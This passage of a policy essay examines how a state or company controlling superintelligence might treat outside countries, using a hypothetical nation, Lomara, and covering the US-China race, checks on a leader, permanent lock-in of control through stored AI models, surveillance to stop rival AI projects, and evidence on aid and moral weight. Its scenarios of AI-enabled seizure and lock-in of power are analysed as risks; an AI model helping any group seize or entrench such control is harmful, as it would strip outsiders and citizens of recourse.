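China's hardware is 27 months behind, but its models are not that far behind. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who describes China as behind the United States "but not by years". He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Unless the first superintelligence is decisive immediately, he sees no reason to expect America to keep a monopoly, since it couldn't keep one on the atomic bomb.

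Chinese models may stay close to American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. Distillation works only if the follower can use the leader's model. If American companies kept their best systems for internal research, Chinese laboratories would have much less to copy, and the gap in hardware would probably matter more. The small gap between models today is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Chinese laboratories would keep up during an intelligence explosion.

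American companies are also closely matched. Google, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Meta, and Anthropic with Amazon have each held the record for the largest data centre. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models. A company that runs its AI on a competitor's computers would have trouble using it to seize power without the competitor noticing.

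METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. This could mean that Anthropic's own figure is too high, or that Anthropic is pulling away from companies that have accelerated less. Outsiders would draw opposite conclusions from the two explanations, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

Rivalry among American companies would let Lomara choose among several suppliers, but it would protect Lomara much less against the American government, which could merge the companies into a single project.

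In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI might find a new drug in days, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is a good reason to be cautious about METR's result, which is mostly about well-defined tasks.

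This argument seems stronger for medicine than for conquest. A government can exempt its army from rules that slow hospitals, and a cyberattack needs no clinical trial. But some delays affect everybody. Even a superintelligence would need time to build mines, factories and power stations, and a controller without them could make few robots, no matter how good its plans were.

### Who could stop the leader in time?

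Other countries can react only to what they notice. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The speed-up is much clearer in the internal models. Even specialists underestimated it, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year. A foreign government such as Indonesia's would probably notice the speed-up later than the specialists did.

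Countries that did notice could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for chip factories, unless the leader shared its model. Chips already in place would keep working, so a refusal would slow the project only gradually. If the project had expected its computing power to double every seven months but it stayed flat instead, the project would have half the planned amount after seven months and a quarter after 14. The threat would therefore be serious for a project that needed several years but weak for one that needed only a few weeks.

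Forethought notes that a coalition could remove the threat of a supply cutoff by including the whole supply chain. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, they would gain some influence over the controller, but outsiders would lose one of their few ways to restrain it. A coalition may therefore be safer for its members than control by one state, but harder for outsiders to resist.

Nuclear weapons are a different kind of check on a controller. China and Russia could threaten to use theirs before a rival became strong enough to disarm them, and a controller would have to be very confident in its AI to risk a nuclear attack. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons. More than half of humanity lives in countries without them, though a nuclear-armed ally protects some of those countries. A standoff between the United States and China would help Lomara if the two competed for its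 friendship, but neither would risk a nuclear war to defend Lomara's right to build its own AI.

Even without such checks, great strength doesn't always bring control. In a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz distinguishes whether AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage from whether the United States could get one soon. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have stone-age tools and have driven off nearly everyone who has tried to contact them. An attempt to dominate China could give both sides dangerous new weapons without giving either a decisive advantage, as in the Cold War.

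These examples show that it is hard to impose a government or a way of life without unacceptable expense or harm. Stopping people from building something is usually easier. The United States could not make Afghanistan a stable democracy, but it would have had little trouble bombing a large Afghan data centre. India mostly leaves the Sentinelese alone, but it would surely intervene if they began enriching uranium. A controller with only narrow power over outsiders could therefore still prevent them from ever catching up. A superintelligence's robots and AI administrators might also make occupation cheaper than it was in Iraq.

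### Why the control might not end

Loyal AI could remove death, mutiny and revolt as threats to a ruler's plans. Foreign invasion has also ended many regimes, and others changed from within as each generation of officials reinterpreted the founders' aims. AGI could reduce both of these threats too.

| What has ended or changed regimes | How AGI could prevent it | What could still go wrong for the controller |
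|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | AI systems go on following the ruler's instructions | The heirs quarrel over who may change them |
| Disloyal soldiers and officials | AI does their work | A hidden flaw or loyalty affects every copy at once |
| Strikes and revolts | The economy runs without the strikers, and AI spots organisers early | The controller's own supporters come to sympathise with the rebels |
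| Foreign rivals | The controller stops any rival from becoming strong enough | Another power has matched it, or it lets one grow |
| New generations with new values | AI systems compare each decision with a stored original | The original gives no clear answer in a changed world |

An old constitution depends on living judges to say what it means, and those judges are replaced over time. A controller could instead store an AI model that understood the founders' wishes in detail, and consult the same model a thousand years later. It could also keep copies to protect against corruption. Suppose there are nine copies, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of corruption in any year, and the controller repairs damaged copies every year by comparing them with the majority. The founders' wishes would be in danger only if at least five copies were corrupted in the same year. The chance of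 that is about one in eight trillion a year, or one in eight million over a million years.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. That is reasonable for worn-out hardware but not for most other causes of failure, since a hacker, a war or a mistake in the original training could affect all nine copies. Storing an instruction perfectly also doesn't settle how to interpret it. A founder who told the AI to "protect our borders" may have had no view about whether a colony on Mars had borders, and two later leaders who disagreed about this could both claim to be loyal to the instruction.

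Permanent control is also only a possibility, and somebody would have to want it. A controller might prefer to leave later generations free, or set an expiry date, as Forethought recommends. But every later leader would have to keep the arrangement flexible, and any one of them could lock it in for good, so permanence is more likely than it would be if each generation could choose afresh.

The same technology could work in outsiders' favour. A controller could permanently instruct its AI never to attack Lomara and to keep sending it a tenth of the profits, and no later president could cancel the instruction. That would be a more reliable promise than any treaty has ever offered a weak country. But Lomara would need a way to check that the AI had that instruction, and it would have to get the terms right the first time.

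### What it would take to prevent a rival

A controller that wanted to prevent a rival superintelligence would have to know what everyone else was building. It could begin with the factories that make advanced chips, which are few and very hard to hide. Large data centres are also fairly easy to find. Cottier and Bye were able to count the cooling towers at a Huawei site without the company's permission. But their highest estimate of the site's capacity is about four times their lowest, and satellites can't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A controller would need inspectors inside the building or monitoring devices in the chips to find that out.

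This might be tolerable if only a few hundred buildings in the world could train a dangerous model. That number would grow if the computing needed to train such a model kept falling tenfold every two years, from an assumed 10^27 operations today. A powerful desktop computer can do about 10^14 operations a second, or 3 × 10^21 in a year. After roughly 11 years of that decline, one desktop could train a dangerous model in a year. The trend may well stop before then, but a controller planning to keep its monopoly for a century could not count on that.

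Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers what this kind of policing might involve. It discusses technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. One example is a nuclear bomb that anybody could make from simple materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be about 8,000 potential bombers, and police who waited for a crime would be too late. Preventing disaster could require constant surveillance of everyone and an authority able to act in every country.

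Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck, while AI screens the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He describes this as what safety might require if individuals could easily cause mass destruction, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse the system. East Germany's secret police needed huge numbers of informers to watch 16 million people. AI could listen to billions of people, in every language, without boredom or pity.

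Whether a monopoly on superintelligence would require monitoring home computers depends on what a weaker AI could do. A system that somebody trained at home in 2037 would face a controller with 11 more years of progress, so it probably couldn't win a war, but it might still be able to help design a virus. If defences against such attacks were good, the controller could watch only large computers. If they were poor, it would have a real safety reason to look into people's homes, and citizens of the controlling state might share its fear of an attack.

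The controller would also judge how dangerous an invention was. It could call a Brazilian laboratory's AI a threat to humanity when the AI mainly threatened the controller's profits, and Brazil would have no independent authority to appeal to. Inspectors looking for illegal AI would incidentally learn a lot about Brazil's companies, army and opposition politicians.

A controller could make its surveillance less intrusive by using an AI inspector that examined a computer, reported only whether the machine was training a forbidden model, and deleted everything else. It could also accept the same inspections at home and let foreign experts check the inspector's code. These measures would make surveillance much less harmful, but a controller with no rivals would face little pressure to adopt them.

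### What non-nuclear states got for accepting inspection

The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor all their nuclear material. Inspectors check records, install cameras and put seals on containers. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they visited its declared sites. Many countries have since signed an additional agreement that lets inspectors take environmental samples and visit more places at short notice. Most people in those countries never notice the inspections because they don't handle nuclear material.

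In return, the non-nuclear states kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the treaty encourages countries that already have the technology to help them develop it. They also got some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, which may have been the largest benefit for countries that did not want to start an arms race.

| | Non-nuclear states under the treaty | Outsiders under a monopoly on superintelligence |
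|---|---|---|
| What they give up | One kind of weapon | A weapon, and possibly the best tool for science, medicine and industry |
| What inspectors look for | Uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and leave physical traces | Chips, which are everywhere, and methods, which are easy to copy |
| Who inspects | An international agency with non-nuclear states on its board | The controller, unless it agrees to something else |
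| What they get | Civilian technology, neighbours without bombs and a promise of disarmament | Whatever they can negotiate |
| How they leave | Three months' notice | Perhaps not at all |

The most important difference from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is what countries would give up. Japan and Germany became two of the world's richest countries without nuclear weapons, but they might not have if the treaty had also banned them from making cars or computers. If superintelligence becomes the main source of new inventions, a country barred from building it will depend on the controller for most of its technological progress. The controller could reduce this dependence by letting outsiders use its AI freely for research, much as the treaty allows civilian reactors, but it could also withdraw that access.

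The treaty also shows how members can lose one way out of an agreement. Its initial term was 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states gave up their best opportunity to demand faster disarmament. Members can still leave if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later. A controller with a decisive strategic advantage would have strong reason to refuse outsiders a similar right to leave.

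Promises of protection have a mixed record as well. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it, but other governments have learned to be wary of giving up weapons in exchange for promises.

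Some countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could have built their own bombs. Sweden, for example, had spent years preparing to build one, so the nuclear powers valued its signature. Few outsiders have an AI project that the leader would make concessions to stop. Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment have the most leverage, but they will lose it once the controller can make everything itself.

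## How much the controllers would care about outsiders

Once a controller can make everything itself, outsiders have little left to bargain with, and their treatment depends on how much the controller cares about them. Moral weight is how much one person's welfare counts in another's decisions. If a controller gives a Lomaran a tenth of the weight it gives an insider, it will move a benefit from the insider to the Lomaran only if the Lomaran would gain more than ten times as much from it. Philosophers disagree about how much weight foreigners should get. Based on the available evidence, estimates of the weight they actually get range from more than half of what insiders get to one two-thousandth.

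### How much weight outsiders should get

Peter Singer, the best-known defender of impartiality, asked readers of a 1972 essay to imagine walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that people should prevent serious harm whenever they can without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He also argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries have the same duty to a child starving in Bengal. An American controller that followed this reasoning would give malaria in Lomara the same urgency as malaria in Ohio.

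David Miller and Thomas Nagel think citizens owe each other more than they owe foreigners. For Miller, a nation is a community with a shared history, whose members have taken on duties to one another somewhat as relatives do. Nagel argued in a 2005 essay that a state owes its citizens a justification for the inequalities its laws produce, because it makes them obey those laws and claims to act in their name. It doesn't force its laws on foreigners, so it owes them no such justification. John Rawls had a similar view. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) summarises it as the idea that cooperating under fair institutions creates duties to compatriots but not to foreigners.

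Nagel's argument gives a controller less justification for putting outsiders second than it gives an ordinary state. If a foreign council decides which computers Lomara may own and sends inspectors to check, it is forcing rules on Lomarans, and Nagel accepted that even a colonial government owes justice to the people it rules. The more tightly a controller governs outsiders, the weaker this justification becomes.

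All three philosophers agree that nobody may kill, enslave or rob foreigners, and that people who can rescue them from starvation or deadly disease at little cost should do so. They disagree about what people owe beyond this minimum. If every Lomaran had enough food, a good clinic and $3,000 a year while insiders had $70 million each, Singer would say that the insiders should give much more. Miller might say that they had met their main duty, although he worried that very unequal wealth lets some nations dominate others. A rich controller could meet the minimum very cheaply, so any of these views would require it to do much more than rich countries do now.

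### The weight implied by American aid

Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002), in *Why World Redistribution Fails*, tried to infer from US foreign aid how much weight the United States gives foreigners. They modelled 118 countries with about 93 percent of the world's people. In the model, each government taxes all earnings at a flat rate and pays everyone the same grant. Higher taxes make incomes more equal but discourage work, so each government chooses the rate that best balances the two effects.

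The economists then imagined one tax for the whole world, set by a planner who counted everybody equally. The planner would take 62 percent of earnings and pay each person $3,112 a year, more than the average income in 73 of the countries. People would work less than half as much, but the gains to the poor would outweigh the loss. The average American would send $16,432 a year abroad. In 1998 the US government gave $33 per American in foreign aid.

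A government that spends its money as it thinks best should get the same value from its last dollar at home as from its last dollar abroad, because otherwise it would move some money. In symbols,

λ(home) = b × (1 − a) × λ(abroad),

where λ is the good that an extra dollar does in each place, *b* is the moral weight of a foreigner and *a* is the share of aid that goes to waste. The model supplies both values of λ, so the economists could calculate *b* × (1 − *a*), after allowing for differences in prices. It came to 0.16 for foreigners on average, 0.08 for Poles, 0.0035 for Indians and 0.0005, or 1/2000, for Ethiopians.

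The 1/2000 is therefore the moral weight multiplied by the share of aid not wasted. Americans might have valued an Ethiopian at 1/2000 of an American and wasted nothing, or valued them equally and believed that 99.95 percent of aid was wasted. If 5 percent arrived, the weight would be 1/100. Kopczuk and colleagues prefer to read the number as a measure of how much waste Americans would have to believe in if they valued foreigners equally.

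The number also depends heavily on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. Other plausible assumptions give results for India from about 1/40 down to 1/10,000. A common and milder assumption is logarithmic utility, under which doubling someone's income does them the same amount of good whether they start with $1,000 or $1 million. Average consumption in the model was about 340 times higher in the United States than in Ethiopia, so the implied weight on an Ethiopian would be about 1/340 under this assumption.

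American aid was so small that the weight implied by that last calculation is little more than the gap in living standards, treated as if the United States had chosen it. A government that had never thought about Ethiopia would get the same score as one that had carefully decided Ethiopians hardly mattered. The method also attributes the whole gap to America, although other rich countries could have closed some of it. On the other hand, Kopczuk and colleagues cite research showing that donors direct aid more by their political and strategic interests than by need, so some of the $33 wasn't generosity.

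### The aid cuts of 2025

Cutting aid would do little harm if nearly all of it went to waste. In January 2025 the Trump administration suspended most foreign aid, and in March it announced that it was cancelling 83 percent of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency. Researchers have since tried to estimate how many people will die as a result.

*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) compared death rates in 133 countries that had received different amounts of USAID money per person between 2001 and 2021. After adjusting for income, doctors, sanitation and other differences, it estimated that the money had prevented about 92 million deaths. It projected 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if the cuts to USAID continued, with a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million. About 4.5 million of those deaths would be among children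 under five. Countries that got a lot of American money often got other donors' money too, so the method may overstate USAID's own effect.

Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, give a much lower estimate of 500,000 to 1 million lives lost, based on spending up to the end of the 2025 fiscal year, or up to 1.6 million if one counts the fall in new commitments. Their estimate is lower partly because it covers a much shorter period. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* projects 4.1 million extra deaths from AIDS alone by 2030, with a range of 1.6 to 6.6 million, if all American funding stopped and nobody replaced it.

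Secretary of State Marco Rubio called such models fake and said that nobody had died because of the cuts. NPR's *It's the first study to gauge what actually happened with HIV deaths* (2026) reports on a study of actual records from Zambia. In regions that USAID had supported, deaths among people receiving HIV treatment rose by 26 percent, or 625 people, in the year after the cuts. The study covers one disease in one country, but it contradicts Rubio. Hindustan Times' *How many people are dying as a result of USAID’s demise?* (2026) concludes from the wider evidence that the cuts have caused fewer deaths than academics imagine but more than Elon Musk, who helped to close the agency, will admit.

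The death estimates provide a rough check on the moral weight that doesn't depend on waste, because they count lives rather than dollars sent. USAID managed more than $35 billion in 2024, and closing it would save about $200 billion by 2030, or roughly $15,000 for each of the 14 million deaths forecast. American officials assessing road safety rules value preventing one death at about $13 million, nearly 900 times as much. If the forecast is ten times too high, the ratio is still about 90. The comparison is crude, since drivers and companies bear most of the cost of safety rules, and aid pays for more than saving lives. But it suggests that waste explains only part of the low weight, unless officials believed that aid was far less effective than it was.

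Britain, Germany and France are giving less aid, as is the United States. *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives projected aid cuts between 2023 and 2026 of 56 percent for the United States, 39 percent for Britain, 36 percent for Germany and 19 percent for France. Health aid from all donors fell by about 21 percent in 2025, according to *Financing the transition*. All four would be natural members of a coalition of democracies, and Lomara would have to rely on the goodwill of governments like theirs.

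### What people say they would give

Ordinary people give foreigners far more weight in surveys. Cappelen and colleagues used the Gallup World Poll to ask 63,788 people in 60 countries to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world, both with the same standard of living. On average, they gave the foreigner 37.5 percent. If utility is logarithmic and respondents wanted the best overall result, they would divide the money in proportion to the weight they gave each person, so a foreigner counted for about 0.6 of a compatriot (37.5 divided by 62.5).

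Respondents could not keep any of the money, so the survey measures how people weigh foreigners against compatriots, but not how they weigh either against themselves. Members of the controlling country or company would be choosing between outsiders' welfare and their own, so 0.6 is probably far too high as a forecast of what they would do.

The survey is more useful for comparing controllers. On a broader measure that included choices between family or friends and strangers at home, people in China, India and Israel gave the more distant person about 26 percent of the money, while people in Ethiopia gave 46 percent. But nationality explained only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals. Around 27 percent of people split the money evenly every time, and 6 percent always gave everything to the person closer to them. If a handful of people end up controlling the AI, their individual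 attitudes toward outsiders may matter more to Lomara than their nationalities.

Other surveys measure support for actual policies. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) draws on answers from 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries, collected in 2021 and 2022. In every country, a majority supported a worldwide tax on millionaires to finance poor countries. A worldwide carbon tax that would fund a basic income for everybody had less support, and in the rich English-speaking countries more people opposed it than supported it. The carbon tax question stated the average rise in people's spending as well as the size of the basic income, and mentioning the rise may have put some respondents off.

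The researchers looked into this by surveying 8,000 more people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain. They described a similar plan, in which companies would buy permits to emit carbon and every adult on Earth would get an equal share of the money. They explained that a typical person in the respondent's country would lose money under the plan. Even so, 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Europeans supported it.

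People might have said yes to look good, so Fabre and colleagues also measured support indirectly. They showed some respondents a list of policies that included the plan and others the same list without it, and asked only how many policies they supported. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who support the plan, without anyone having to reveal a view on a single policy. That share was 52 percent in the United States and 72 percent in Europe, close to the direct answers. When the researchers offered a petition that they would report to the head of state's office, European support fell by seven points and American support hardly changed. But Americans who read a list of arguments for and against the plan were 11 points less likely to back it.

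Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, surveyed another 12,001 people in the United States, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and seven European countries. His "acceptance" figures exclude indifferent respondents, so they are higher than the share of all respondents who expressed support. By that measure, 81 percent accepted a minimum tax on billionaires' wealth, and 70 percent accepted rich countries giving at least 0.7 percent of their national income in aid. Fifty percent supported, and 28 percent opposed, a tax on the richest 3 percent of humanity that would move 5 percent of the world's income to the poor.

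Respondents also divided the money from a worldwide wealth tax among five uses, four of them at home. They gave 17.5 percent to schools, clinics and clean energy in the poorest countries, slightly less than an equal share. In another task, they redrew the distribution of the world's income. Those who finished and were satisfied with the result chose an average minimum income of $247 a month, and almost half of them chose a distribution that would make them poorer. The 43 percent who skipped the task may have been less generous.

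These answers are more generous than current policy but still some way from impartial. A minimum of $247 a month is about $3,000 a year. With logarithmic utility, someone living on $60,000 a year who thought this minimum was right would give the world's poorest people a weight of about 1/20. That is 17 times the 1/340 implied by American aid.

### Why policy gives less than voters say they would

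Fabre cites the 1/2000 estimate and argues that government action does not reflect what people want. If he is right, something is stopping voters' generosity from becoming policy.

The best-supported explanation is that voters rarely think about the subject. Fabre began his survey with open questions, before respondents knew its topic. Their most common worries and wishes were about money and the cost of living, and almost nobody wished for redistribution between countries. He also asked people to choose between imaginary election programmes with randomly selected policies. Adding a tax on millionaires, with 30 percent of the money going to poor countries, made a programme four percentage points more likely to win, while cutting aid made it four points less likely. The average policy changed the result by six points, so a politician who cuts aid and promises cheaper groceries could easily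 gain votes overall.

The typical respondent also underestimated support for the worldwide carbon plan in their own country by 16 points. If politicians make the same mistake, they may avoid a policy that would win votes. Fabre and colleagues suggest this and several other possible explanations for governments' behaviour, including the political influence of the rich and a habit of treating politics as a national matter, but they didn't test which is correct.

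The surveys may also overstate voters' generosity, because many of the popular policies would tax billionaires or millionaires, and few respondents are either. In Fabre's later survey, 41 percent agreed that their own taxes should go towards solving global problems and 28 percent disagreed. A levy that would raise the price of flights by 30 percent was the least popular of ten global policies in every country. In the five-country survey, 62 percent wanted more foreign aid, but only 17 percent wanted it unconditionally. The other supporters most often asked for proof that the money would reach people in need.

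Fabre did test whether people support such policies only because they think the policies will never happen. He told a random half of his respondents about real negotiations on global taxes and aid. They became more likely to expect large transfers to poor countries, and their support rose slightly. That is encouraging, but reading about tax negotiations is very different from having to pay the tax.

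Insiders' goodwill protects outsiders only if some insiders will punish a government for ignoring it. A dictator would not face even that weak pressure. A company that has promised to benefit humanity would face it mainly from its staff and customers.

### Would abundance make generosity cheap?

A controller with superintelligence might be so rich that even a little concern for outsiders could make those outsiders rich too. There are about 23 people outside the United States for every American, so giving every outsider $1,000 a year would cost each American about $23,000. That is about a third of a $70,000 income, 3 percent of a $700,000 income and 0.03 percent of a $70 million income.

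Logarithmic utility gives a simple rule for how much a controller would share. Suppose it divides a fixed total income between insiders, who get *c* each, and outsiders, who get *d* each, and an outsider's welfare has weight *w*. An extra dollar does an insider 1/*c* of good and an outsider 1/*d*, which the controller counts as *w*/*d*. It will go on moving money until the two are equal, so

*d* = *w* × *c*.

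Each outsider ends up with *w* times an insider's income, however many outsiders there are. The table shows these incomes for an American controller, using the weights from the evidence above.

| Weight on an outsider | Basis | Outsider's income if insiders have $700,000 | Outsider's income if insiders have $70 million | Outsiders' share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full impartiality | $700,000 | $70 million | 96% |
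| 0.6 | Dividing money between two strangers | $420,000 | $42 million | 93% |
| 1/20 | Minimum income chosen in Fabre's survey | $35,000 | $3.5 million | 53% |
| 1/340 | American aid, with logarithmic utility | $2,100 | $206,000 | 6% |
| 1/2000 | American aid, as Kopczuk and colleagues calculated it | $350 | $35,000 | 1% |

In the bottom row, insiders with incomes of $70 million a year leave each outsider $35,000, enough for a comfortable life today. Insiders with $700,000 leave each outsider $350, less than a dollar a day. The hopeful argument therefore depends on how much richer AI makes the controller. Giving every American $700,000 a year would take about twice the world's present output, and giving them $70 million would take about 200 times present output. An AI boom that only doubled the world economy could leave outsiders with very little.

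The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because Kopczuk and colleagues got 1/2000 by assuming that the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer than it does with logarithmic utility. The weight of 1/340 fits the formula better, and it raises the outsider's income about sixfold. But the argument is limited because that weight came from the ratio between Ethiopian and American living standards in the late 1990s. The formula reproduces this ratio, so everyone gets richer but outsiders stay 340 times poorer than insiders.

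Abundance doesn't make equality less of a sacrifice. Assuming logarithmic utility, a controller that gave each outsider 0.6 times the weight of one of its own people would hand over 93 percent of everything, because there are so many more outsiders. Giving up 93 percent of one's income would then reduce welfare as much at $70 million as at $70,000. Abundance does make it easier to provide the minimum that Singer, Miller and Nagel all accept, because that minimum takes a smaller share of a larger income.

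A small minority of generous people within the controlling group might be enough to support outsiders. If every American had $70 million a year and one in a hundred gave away nearly all of it, those donors could give every outsider about $30,000 a year. Some people would surely want to, since more than a quarter of those in the 60-country survey treated strangers and people close to them alike. But donors would need to own a share of the wealth and be allowed to send it abroad, so this couldn't happen if a ruler kept everything.

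The formula leaves out several things that could make a controller less generous, including waste. If half of what the controller sends is lost on the way, outsiders get half as much, although the two weights based on American aid already allow for the waste of the 1990s. Rivalry could matter more, because a state competing with China for military power or control of resources in space could always use more money, even if a person with $70 million may have little use for another million. Some people also want to be richer than everyone else, and no amount of growth can satisfy all of them.

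A controller that could easily afford to help outsiders might still not do so, for fear that they would build a rival AI. If Lomara's 20 million people each had $35,000 a year, their combined $700 billion would be enough to build some very large data centres. The controller might prefer to send food, medicine and entertainment, which are harder to turn into a rival AI. It might also keep Lomara poor on purpose. In that case, giving Lomara's people more moral weight would help them only if it outweighed the controller's fear.

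The formula treats all income as the controller's to divide, but outsiders also produce things of their own. If the average Lomaran already earns $3,000 and the formula allots $350, the controller has no reason to send anything, and one that followed the formula literally would take the other $2,650. Here, a rule against robbing foreigners would protect Lomarans better than a little concern for their welfare. Lomarans would do best to keep some means of earning a living without the controller's help.

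### Does power make people care less?

The calculation also assumes that the weight the controller gives outsiders stays the same as its power grows. Psychologists have tested whether power makes people less attentive to others, with mixed results.

In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. The students then drew a letter E on their foreheads. A third of those who had written about having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated this experiment and nine others in psychology with more than 3,400 people at 20 sites and online, did not find this effect.

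A 2008 study by Gerben van Kleef and colleagues dealt more directly with compassion. The researchers paired 118 students to tell each other about painful experiences. Students who generally felt more powerful responded with less distress and less compassion. But they measured the students' sense of power rather than changing it, so people who are less moved by others may simply feel more powerful.

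Research on wealth has also produced conflicting findings. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2010 that people of lower social class were more generous, starting with an experiment on 115 people. In 2015, Martin Korndörfer and colleagues mostly found the reverse in large national surveys, with richer and better-educated people more likely to give to charity and to volunteer. Great wealth may not make a controller's members less generous, but they might become far richer than anyone in these surveys.

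Experiments with real money and real authority are more relevant. In two studies, with 478 and 240 participants, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) put people in charge of small groups and let them decide how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. People who scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of having power.

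These experiments are weak evidence about governments. A student who has power for an hour over a few people in the same building is in a very different position from a president, who has to consider advisers, laws and an election. Presidents have also spent decades competing for power, so they may differ from students even before taking office. Bendahan's result is still a reason for outsiders not to rely on picking a kind controller. The leaders in his experiments took more when they had more opportunity, and a controller of superintelligence would have more opportunity than any ruler in history.

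## Whether the benefits would reach outsiders

Outsiders would gain something from transformative AI even if its controller cared nothing about them, because companies want customers and useful knowledge is hard to keep secret. How much they gained would depend on what the controller was willing to sell and whether outsiders could still earn enough to buy it. To get more, they would need benefit sharing, deliberate efforts to give people in other countries access to AI's resources, services or profits.

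### What spreads without a decision to share

If AI makes a water pump cheaper to design and build, a Lomaran farmer can buy one for less, whoever owns the AI. Knowledge spreads even more easily, since a doctor anywhere can use a published treatment. Medicines tend to take longer. Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached patients in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for about $350, and foreign aid later paid for much of Africa's treatment. Millions of people died in the meantime. The drugs arrived partly because Indian factories could copy them and Indian law allowed it. If nobody outside the controller's territory can copy what its AI invents, outsiders may have no low-cost supplier like Cipla.

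People in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in January 2025, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). All three companies excluded China, Russia, Iran and a few other states. A ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. That August, OpenAI launched a plan in India for less than $5 a month, and it later offered the plan free there for a year. OpenAI was competing for users in a huge market, and a monopolist would have less reason to charge so little.

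Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dennis and colleagues report that by early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used the free Chinese model DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. A developer can stop publishing new models, but it can't take back the ones people have already downloaded.

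Basic use of AI is spreading fairly well. Microsoft put the share of working-age people using generative AI in the second half of 2025 at 24.7 percent in the global North and 14.1 percent in the global South. That gap is much smaller than the gap in incomes, though it widened during the year. But Microsoft counts a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay the same as an engineer who runs a hundred AI agents.

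Computing capacity is far more concentrated. Two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind leading AI, according to an estimate in The Next Web. Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Many people lack even an internet connection. The UN Secretary-General told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that a third of humanity was still offline, according to UN News' *Guterres*. In sub-Saharan Africa, 63 percent of people were offline in 2023.

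### What could stop it

Governments could restrict exports. The United States already limits sales of advanced chips, with help from Japan and the Netherlands, mainly to hold back China. In January 2025 it published a rule that would also have put conditions on exporting the weights of advanced models, but dropped it four months later. Dennis and colleagues expect leading states to become more reluctant to share AI as it becomes more important to their security, which would leave outsiders with easier access to less important systems.

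A company could also keep its best models for itself. At present, a company that holds a model back risks losing customers to a rival. A company without rivals might earn more by using its AI to invent drugs and selling the drugs than by renting the AI to other drug makers. Lomarans could then buy the drugs but would have no part in the industry.

The biggest threat to poorer countries may be losing their customers. Many of them compete on cheap labour, an advantage that Dennis and colleagues warn AI could erode. Lomara will always have something to sell, even if the controller's machines are better at everything, as long as those machines have more valuable work to do, but its workers might not earn a living wage. If a robot can sew a shirt for 10 cents, nobody will pay a Lomaran more than that to sew the same one.

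Cheaper goods could make up for some of the lost income. Suppose AI halves the price of goods that make up half of a Lomaran family's spending, while rent and food stay the same. The family's usual shopping then costs 25 percent less, so the family is better off if its income falls by less than a quarter. A family whose only earner loses a job at a call centre is much worse off, even with a good free tutor on its phone.

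### Resources, access and profits

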